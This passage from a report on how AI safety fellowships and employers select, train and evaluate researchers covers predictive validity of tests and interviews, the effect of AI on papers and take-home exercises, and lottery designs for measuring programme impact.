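Doctoral students are a closer comparison for alignment researchers. Many American graduate schools have used the GRE to choose them. It includes a general test of verbal and quantitative reasoning and subject tests of knowledge in particular disciplines. In 2001 Kuncel, Hezlett and Ones pooled the research on what GRE scores predict, and the table shows the validities they estimated.

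| Outcome | Verbal | Quantitative | Subject test | Undergraduate grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grades in graduate school | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Ratings by faculty | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Finishing the degree | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| Research output | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.21 | No data |
| Citations | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.24 | No data |

The general test predicts how well students do in class and what their professors think of them much better than it predicts how much research they produce. It predicts citations somewhat better than output, but even a correlation of 0.23 explains only 5% of the variance. All the citation data and most of the output data come from a single 1966 report on applicants for US National Science Foundation fellowships.

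The subject tests were the best predictors of every outcome in the table. This supports the view that knowledge of the field matters, although able and enthusiastic students also tend to learn more about their subject.

Several newer studies found that the GRE predicts little or nothing about research. *The Limitations of the GRE in Predicting Success in Biomedical Graduate School* (Moneta-Koehler, Brown and colleagues, 2017) found that scores did not help predict which biomedical students at Vanderbilt University finished a doctorate, published more first-author papers or won a fellowship. *Analyzing admissions metrics as predictors of graduate GPA* (2021) describes a similar pattern across science and engineering, where scores predict graduate grades better than they predict completion.

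*Can the GRE predict valued outcomes?* discusses a study of four American universities in which men who dropped out of science and engineering doctorates had averaged 742 out of 800 on the quantitative test, compared with 723 for those who finished. The usual objection is that these programmes admit hardly anyone with a low score, so the result can't show how someone with a score of 500 would have done. Collider bias is also a problem, because applicants admitted despite lower scores tend to be stronger in other ways, which can hide the test's predictive value.

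*Comment on "Rubric-based holistic review represents a change from traditional graduate admissions approaches"* (2023) criticises physics studies on both grounds. It cites a study of 138 psychology students that avoided collider bias and found correlations of 0.55 to 0.70 between GRE scores and how well students learned and used quantitative methods. These correlations are strong evidence about learning, but they don't settle whether GRE scores predict research performance.

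The best answer to the objection also comes from Vanderbilt. Sealy, Saunders and colleagues (2019), in *The GRE over the entire range of scores lacks predictive ability*, studied a programme that recruited students from underrepresented groups into biomedical research. It collected GRE scores but ignored them when choosing students, whose scores ranged from the 1st to the 91st percentile. Low scorers therefore didn't need other strengths to make up for their scores, and scores still weren't associated with success. But this is one programme in one area of science, and because it had nobody in the top 9% of test-takers, it can't show whether differences within that group matter, as SMPY's results suggest they do.

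### The MD-PhD study

American MD-PhD programmes train doctors to do research and typically take about eight years. In *Admissions to MD-PhD programs* (2025), Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues checked whether applications predicted alumni's later careers. They had survey data on 4,659 alumni of 80 programmes who had finished all their training. They knew each person's undergraduate grades, medical school admission test scores, time between college and medical school, and details such as age and sex.

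Machine-learning models that combined all this information could not predict who finished within eight years, who later worked somewhere that does research, or who spent at least half their time on research. Comparing only the top and bottom fifths for grades or test scores didn't help either.

Brass and colleagues also had fuller records for 593 people who entered the programmes at the University of Pennsylvania and the Albert Einstein College of Medicine. These included the admissions committees' overall scores, which reflected interviews as well as the written application. Even with those scores, the models couldn't identify the 70 people who left without completing both degrees. Applicants' grades and test scores didn't predict how many papers they published from their doctorates, or how prestigious the journals were. Those papers didn't help predict where people later worked.

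This is discouraging for selectors, but range restriction and collider bias could both have hidden a real relationship, since everyone in the study had already won a place and all the alumni in the larger group had graduated. The result therefore doesn't show that the committees could have admitted people at random.

The outcome measures are also poor indicators of research quality. About 80% of the alumni worked in places the study counted as a success, such as universities and drug companies. The rest may have preferred treating patients, which a test of reasoning and scientific knowledge was unlikely to predict. An earlier study of Vanderbilt's MD-PhD students, *Validity of the Medical College Admission Test for predicting MD–PhD student outcomes*, is more relevant to research quality. It found that scores did not usefully predict students' number of publications, but it too covered only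 admitted students.

### The Yale fellowship

The same problem arose in a small programme closer to AI safety, an introductory fellowship on effective altruism run by a student group at Yale. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and it has brought many people into alignment. The organisers interviewed and scored 151 applicants over five rounds between autumn 2018 and summer 2020. They later found that the scores had not predicted how engaged the fellows became.

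A reader suggested that range restriction might explain the result. The organisers agreed this was a concern, especially for two rounds in which they admitted only about 15 of 37 and 15 of 40 interviewees. If scores correlated at 0.3 with engagement among everyone interviewed, the correlation among the top 40% would be only about 0.17, which is too small to detect reliably in a group of 15.

The organisers admitted most applicants in the two spring rounds, so their own choices should have caused less range restriction. But applicants also selected themselves by filling in a form, doing some reading and turning up for an interview. The organisers concluded that their scores added little to this self-selection, but they did not advise other groups to stop selecting. Engagement with a student group is also very different from producing valuable research.

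### A model that outperformed tenure committees

Selectors can predict more once a researcher has a publication record. In *Tenure Analytics* (2015), Bertsimas, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used statistical models of scholars' first five years of publications to forecast academic success in operations research, the mathematics of planning and logistics. The forecasts were much better when the models included how central a scholar was in networks of citations and co-authors than when they used citation counts alone.

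Bertsimas and colleagues then compared the models' selections with real tenure decisions for 54 scholars who had been assistant professors in top-ten departments. The scholars the models selected went on to have more papers in leading journals, more citations and higher h-indexes than those the committees tenured.

The comparison gives the models an advantage, because they were built to predict publication and citation records, while the committees also had to consider teaching and the department's needs. A central position in a network may reflect a famous supervisor or useful connections as well as good ideas. But the committees had all the information the models used and much more, so they probably gave too little weight to the published record. Sinatra and colleagues' work on physicists also suggests that past papers are informative, provided there are enough of them.

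### When AI can write the paper and do the test

A publication record predicts later work only if the papers show what their authors can do. Whether they do is becoming less certain, especially in theoretical subjects, where AI systems can now prove major results. *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), by the organisers of a leading conference in theoretical computer science, explains that it is now much easier to write a paper on an important problem without understanding it.

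The organizers of the 2027 conference are trying out new rules. Nobody may submit more than five papers. Submissions are public, carry the authors' names, and must include a video in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may use AI. The conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, about twice as many as in each of the two previous years.

Putting names on public submissions gives authors a reason not to send in work that would embarrass them. The video is a weaker check on understanding, because an author can rehearse an explanation that an AI system wrote, whereas live questions are harder to prepare for. Lance Fortnow, a theoretical computer scientist, reports in *How Will We Judge?* (2026) that a group of faculty in the field has proposed that hiring committees consider no more than three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, along with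 any earlier ones, and test how well the candidate understands them.

The limit would remove much of the advantage of producing papers in bulk and leave a committee time to ask about each one. It would also favour people who were publishing before AI became so capable, because their older papers still count in full and someone entering alignment research in 2027 will have no such papers.

Take-home exercises have the same weakness. *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (Tristan Hume, 2026) describes a test at Anthropic in which applicants to one engineering team had to make a program run faster on a simulated chip. Claude Opus 4 did better than most applicants given the same time, though the test could still identify the very best. Claude Opus 4.5 then matched even those applicants, and the team had to redesign the test. Much stronger models have come out since. On MATS's research-taste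 test, too, applicants who cheated with AI did about as well as the best group.

An employer could ban AI and supervise the test, but the test would then measure how people work without tools they will use every day on the job. Allowing AI makes the test more realistic, but it may no longer separate the candidates. If AI alone can get nearly full marks, everyone who uses it competently will get them too. A test that allows AI would therefore need tasks where the person's own judgement still visibly affects the result.

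Live interviews and supervised knowledge tests are less exposed to this problem, and both predicted performance well in research on hiring. But they take far more of the selectors' time than reading a list of publications. Interviewing each of the roughly 2,200 applicants to MATS for summer 2026 for half an hour would take 1,100 hours, more than six months of full-time work for one interviewer.

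## How AI safety programmes and employers could choose and train people

Whether a fellowship should spend 1,100 hours interviewing every applicant depends on how much better its fellows would be as a result. A simple formula gives a rough answer:

average gain = validity × selection intensity

Selection intensity is the gap between the average score of the people chosen and that of all applicants, in standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, it depends only on the share chosen, and is 2.06 when 1 in 20 applicants are chosen. The people chosen should then do work about 0.6 standard deviations better than the average applicant would have if the validity is 0.3, and about 1.0 better if it is 0.5.

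| Share chosen | Selection intensity | Gain with validity 0.1 | Gain with validity 0.3 | Gain with validity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| 1 in 5 | 1.40 | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| 1 in 20 | 2.06 | 0.21 | 0.62 | 1.03 |
| 1 in 100 | 2.67 | 0.27 | 0.80 | 1.33 |

A weak predictor (validity 0.3) gives a larger gain with 20 applicants per place (0.62) than a much better predictor gives with two (0.40). A validity of 0.3 is realistic, since reviewers' grades at MATS correlated with mentors' ratings at about 0.35, but nobody knows how well those ratings predict the value of later research.

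The gain matters more if a few people produce most of the value. Suppose the best tenth of applicants would produce 65% of it. Choosing 1 in 20 with a validity of 0.3 would then give a group that produces about 2.5 times as much per person as a random group. (This assumes that value follows a lognormal curve and that the validity refers to its logarithm.)

Even so, the same predictor misses most of the best people. Among 2,000 applicants, 100 will be in the top 5% for later work. A fellowship that fills 100 places using a predictor with a validity of 0.3 would admit about 14 of them, compared with 5 in a lottery.

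Selectors gain almost nothing from carefully ranking applicants near the cut-off unless they have new information, such as from an interview. In this example, the applicant ranked first would do better work than the one ranked 100th about 65% of the time, but the one ranked 80th would do better work than the one ranked 120th only about 52% of the time.

Attracting more applicants of the same kind also helps less and less. Going from 20 applicants per place to 40 raises the gain from 0.62 to 0.70. Raising the validity from 0.30 to 0.35 does slightly more, without requiring another 2,000 applicants. MATS concluded from its own records that the applicant pool limits the quality of its fellows more than the scoring does. If so, it needs to attract different kinds of applicants more than it needs to increase their number.

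### Routes into the field in 2026

Most programmes for new researchers are fellowships. Kairos and Constellation, which both run AI safety programmes, count more than 20 research fellowships launched over the past few years.

MATS's *Autumn 2026* describes a two-stage admission process. Applicants first choose among seven broad tracks, such as empirical research, policy or biosecurity. Those who pass then apply to particular mentors, much as they would to PhD supervisors. MATS sends referees its own questions instead of asking for a letter, and it bans language models in applications unless a form allows them. It doesn't require prior experience in AI safety.

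Fellows meet their mentor for at least an hour a week. Most also meet weekly with a research manager, who follows their progress and helps when they get stuck. Fellows in the group with mentors from Anthropic hear project pitches and try projects out for about a week before they state their preferences.

Pivotal, a smaller fellowship with 129 alumni, accepts around 3% of applicants. It selects fellows through a video interview, a task set by the mentor and a personal interview.

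AI companies also run fellowships. More than 200 people have taken part in Anthropic's since early 2025. Fellows spend four months on a project that an Anthropic researcher proposes and they help to shape. Applicants don't need a doctorate, publications or experience in machine learning, because Anthropic cares more about whether they can carry out research. Over 65% of fellows have published work from the programme, and over 35% have joined the company full time. The hiring rate is weak evidence that the fellowship makes people better researchers, because Anthropic chooses the fellows and then uses the four months to help decide whom to hire.

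OpenAI (2026) announced a similar pilot, which runs from September 2026 to February 2027. The company requires references, puts research ability and technical judgement ahead of credentials, and expects fellows to produce a substantial output such as a paper or dataset. Fellows receive a stipend, computing support and mentoring, but no access to OpenAI's internal systems.

People who can't leave a job or degree can join a part-time programme such as SPAR, which pairs newcomers with mentors remotely for three months. SPAR offered more than 130 projects in spring 2026. Mentors review applications as they arrive, so applying early helps.

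The hiring managers, research leads and funders whom MATS interviewed in late 2025 trusted their own experience of working with a candidate, or a strong reference from a respected colleague, more than credentials, interviews or publications. They gave little weight to ordinary academic references because professors tend to praise all their students.

In MATS's records, having a referee from an AI safety organisation predicted who got in much better than it predicted how well they did. Relying on such references also favours people who already have contacts in the field, though it is understandable when senior staff have little time to supervise a bad hire. Some interviewees wanted every mentor to fill in the same detailed evaluation when a fellow leaves, which would at least make references easier to compare.

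### Searching for exceptional ability

People who think alignment needs a few extraordinary minds would want programmes to search for them. About 235 people a year finished competing in the Mathematical Olympiad in the period Agarwal and Gaulé studied, and one person could write to all of them. Supporting those who accept would cost more than finding them, about $92,000 a year each at the stipend MATS pays in its extension.

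The best reason to look for talent in poorer countries is that Olympiad contestants from those countries later produced less mathematics than equally high scorers from richer countries, partly because they had fewer places to train. In *Applying to International Opportunity*, Adhar, Odhiambo and Poensgen (2026) asked a large sample of Africans who were considering graduate school abroad what stood in their way. Major barriers included lack of money, lack of information and difficulty showing foreign universities their ability. A programme could remove some of these barriers by paying for travel and tests and explaining how selection works.

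MATS already covers travel and housing and accepts all nationalities, and about half of its fellows are international. But that share includes fellows from rich countries such as Canada, so it doesn't show that MATS reaches talented people in poor countries.

The strongest objection to searching for medallists is that exceptionally able people may not be interested in research. Most of SMPY's highest scorers never published any. Programmes and employers should therefore offer medallists a short project first, and long-term support only to those who enjoy it. They could also do harm if they made medals a requirement, since many newcomers already worry that they aren't clever enough. They can avoid this by keeping the ordinary route open alongside the one for medallists.

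### Teaching more people

Courses teach people whom a fellowship would reject for knowing too little. ML4Good runs free eight-day residential courses, with one track for people with some technical background and another for those interested in policy, strategy or operations. Eight days of teaching and accommodation cost far less than ten weeks of fellowship stipends and computing.

The case for courses rests on Jones's work on the burden of knowledge and on SMPY's educational dose studies, but neither shows that a short course changes what people go on to do. Jones's evidence is about years of training, and an eight-day course can do little more than show people what they need to learn next.

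Another objection is that the field may not need more beginners. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* concludes that new research programmes would be most useful if they were aimed at more senior people or filled particular gaps, such as computer security. Kairos and Constellation think skilled generalists are now scarcer than researchers. A course for experienced engineers or managers would therefore probably be more useful than another introductory course for students.

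### Adding mentors

This option mainly takes up mentors' time, much of which would otherwise go into their own research. SPAR asks mentors for 2 to 10 hours a week, or 26 to 130 hours over three months. To find enough people, it accepts mentors with about as much research experience as a late-stage doctoral student or a MATS fellow, so some may have been learning the subject themselves only a year earlier.

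Mentors who are early in their careers could work well. Malmgren and colleagues found that prolific mathematicians' early students did better than their later ones. But MATS alumni got least from mentors who were busy or inexperienced, and inexperienced mentors have had less time to develop research taste, which is what newcomers most need from them. Waldinger's study of dismissed professors is the best evidence that surroundings matter, but it concerns the loss of outstanding mathematicians, so it gives little reason to expect much from a mentor who is only slightly ahead of the fellow.

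Research managers could ease the shortage of mentors by helping with planning, deadlines and practical problems, which leaves mentors free to discuss the research. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* points out that a great research manager doesn't have to be a great researcher, though good research managers are also hard to find.

### Trial projects

If persistence matters most, selectors should watch people work in a trial. Research on hiring also supports trials, since work samples predicted performance moderately well. A four-week trial for 200 finalists would cost about $900,000 at the $5,000 monthly stipend that MATS pays its autumn fellows, and would also take up supervisors' time. An unpaid trial would be cheaper but would exclude people who have to earn a living or look after children, even if they are persistent.

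Neel Nanda's training process is the closest thing to a trial in the MATS records. MATS reports that mentors ranked 57% of his trainees who also applied through the main process, compared with 19% of all finalists in the empirical track. The result is encouraging, but Nanda had already selected and trained these applicants, and he may have ranked some of them himself.

The main difficulty with trial projects is their length. Hiring managers told MATS that even three-month projects are often too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision. Yet some of them wanted four-week trials, because they could then assess four or five times as many people. A short trial can show who can do the work at all. To learn about persistence in four weeks, selectors would probably have to choose a problem on which the obvious approach fails and see what each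 person tries next. Nobody seems to have tested whether this predicts anything about a person's later research.

### Brief funding and renewal

People who stress the role of chance would fund many newcomers for a short time and renew funding for those who do well. MATS seems to do this already. Its fellows can apply to continue for another 6 to 12 months, and MATS pays them $7,680 a month plus $8,000 for computing.

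But MATS renews roughly 80% of the fellows who apply, so the second decision selects very little (a selection intensity of 0.35). Even if performance during the fellowship predicted later work with a validity of 0.5, selection would improve average later performance by only 0.17 standard deviations, compared with 0.64 if MATS renewed one in four.

Based on the published stipends and computing budgets, a ten-week fellowship costs about $30,000 per fellow and a six-month extension about $94,000, not counting housing and staff. The money that funds 120 newcomers and extensions for 96 of them could instead fund 240 newcomers and 57 extensions, but the fellowship would need twice as many mentors at the start.

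Luck has a large effect on a single ten-week project, which is a serious objection to renewing only one fellow in four. Fellows who knew those odds might also choose safe projects that produce a quick paper, and some good applicants wouldn't move to another country on those terms. Renewing about half the fellows after a longer first period would be a reasonable compromise, though no programme has compared the options.

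### What rejection costs

However a programme selects people, it will reject most of those who would have done the best work, so what those people do next matters a great deal. In Wang and colleagues' study, narrowly missing a grant caused some scientists to leave the NIH system permanently.

Applying already takes a lot of time. MATS estimated that the first form for summer 2026 took one to two hours, so about 2,200 applicants spent between 2,200 and 4,400 hours on it. MATS promised its 120 fellows at least one hour a week with a mentor for 12 weeks, which comes to at least 1,440 hours. One discouraged applicant, replying to *Should I apply to a 3.5% acceptance-rate fellowship?*, pointed out that people in this position often apply to as many programmes as they have energy for, so applying to one means not applying to another.

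Rejection letters could limit the damage with little effort. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026) analyses letters from about 20 organisations. Almost all invited people to apply again, whether or not they had come close to being accepted. Nearly half recommended BlueDot's introductory courses, though this can frustrate people who have already taken them. ML4Good has seven versions of its letter, including ones for near misses and overqualified people. Horizon, which runs a policy programme, invites its best rejected applicants to an expenses-paid workshop in Washington.

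*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* suggests that programmes should let applicants whom another programme narrowly rejected skip the first round. It also reports that many fellowships have very low acceptance rates but still admit fewer people than they have room for. Because it is so hard to predict how well borderline applicants will do, leaving those places empty is hard to justify unless there are too few mentors.

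The reason given for a rejection can affect whether people apply again. Bapna, Benson and Funk (2021), in *Rejection Communication and Women's Job-Search Persistence*, ran a randomised experiment with candidates whom a staffing company had rejected. Women were less likely than men to apply again, but the gap almost disappeared when the company cited "fit" instead of "quality", or gave no reason. A fellowship shouldn't tell people they were a poor fit if that isn't true, but it can tell applicants who came close that they did.

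### Finding out whether a programme works

None of the AI safety programmes Thomas-Walters examined had published a comparison of its alumni with similar people who didn't take part, though ML4Good aims to publish one for its next cohort.

Following up rejected applicants is the simplest way to start. *The Impact of Postgraduate Health Technology Innovation Training* (Wall, Hellman and colleagues, 2016) did this for a Stanford fellowship that teaches people to invent medical devices. The fellowship interviewed about 24 finalists each year and admitted 12. The researchers looked up 93 alumni and 120 rejected finalists, mostly on LinkedIn. They found that 60% of alumni worked in health technology, compared with 35% of rejected finalists. Among those who weren't practising doctors, 72% of alumni and 48% of rejected finalists held management posts.

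The fellowship may well have caused part of this gap, but the groups differed from the start. Doctors made up 38% of the alumni and 19% of the rejected finalists. The people collecting the data recognised some alumni by name, which could have affected how they classified jobs. Anyone who reapplied and got in was also left out of the rejected group, which removed some of its most persistent members.

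That last problem would be large at MATS, where 569 of about 2,200 applicants for summer 2026 said they had applied before. MATS didn't ask them when, so it couldn't tell which of them had nearly been accepted.

Comparing applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed, much as Agarwal and Gaulé did with Olympiad medals, would reduce the difference between the groups. This works best when a score alone decides who gets in. At MATS, mentors decide, and they may notice things that no score records. People on the MATS waiting list would still be a better comparison group than all rejected applicants.

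A lottery among borderline applicants is better still, because those admitted and those rejected then differ only by chance. In 2022, the British Academy began awarding small research grants by lottery among applications that met its quality standard. A fellowship could admit its strongest applicants as usual and draw lots only for the last few places.

The table shows roughly how many people each design needs for an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual threshold for statistical significance, if half of them are admitted.

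| Share who succeed without the programme | With the programme | People needed in a lottery | People needed in a near-miss comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 110 | 440 |
| 65% | 75% | 650 | 2,600 |
| 70% | 75% | 2,500 | 10,000 |
| 2% | 4% | 2,300 | 9,100 |

The near-miss design needs about four times as many people because the people admitted also have higher scores, so researchers have to separate the effect of admission from the effect of the score. The exact factor depends on how scores are spread around the cut-off.

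MATS now runs three cohorts a year. If it allocated 30 places in each by lottery among 60 borderline applicants, 180 people would enter the study every year. The study could detect a rise from 50% to 75% in the share working in the field with less than a year's intake, but detecting a rise from 65% to 75% would take nearly four years. If several programmes together allocated a tenth of the 2,000 to 2,500 places expected in 2026 by lottery, with one applicant rejected for each one accepted, in under two years they would enrol the 650 people needed to detect the smaller rise. Even if a fellowship doubled someone's chance of becoming an outstanding researcher from 2% to 4%, no single programme could detect this in a reasonable time (last row of the table).

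People who run fellowships have reasons to refuse to admit fellows by lottery. Mentors volunteer their time and want to choose whom they work with. Effects on careers take 6 to 18 months to appear, and some organisers think powerful AI is too close to wait that long, or to accept weaker fellows for the sake of a study. But a small lottery would barely lower the standard. Suppose a programme has 2,000 applicants and 100 places, and its selection scores correlate at 0.3 with later performance. Drawing the last 20 places from the 40 people ranked 81st to 120th would lower expected performance by about 0.015 standard deviations for each of those places. Mentors could keep a veto by listing in advance everyone they would be glad to take.

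A lottery measures a programme's effect on borderline applicants, but the strongest applicants might gain more or might have succeeded anyway. Some applicants who lose the lottery will join another fellowship, so the result shows how much better the programme is than the alternatives. If researchers use quality of work as the outcome, the judges shouldn't know who was admitted.

Programmes can start with an easier test, such as comparing two rejection letters. MATS rejects about 2,080 applicants per cohort. Sending each letter to half of them would be almost enough to detect a rise in the reapplication rate from 20% to 25%, and nobody would lose a place.

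None of these designs can show whether someone just as good would otherwise have got the fellow's new job. To find out, a programme has to ask employers who their second choice was. If the second choice was equally good, the fellowship has helped one person's career without adding to the field's research.
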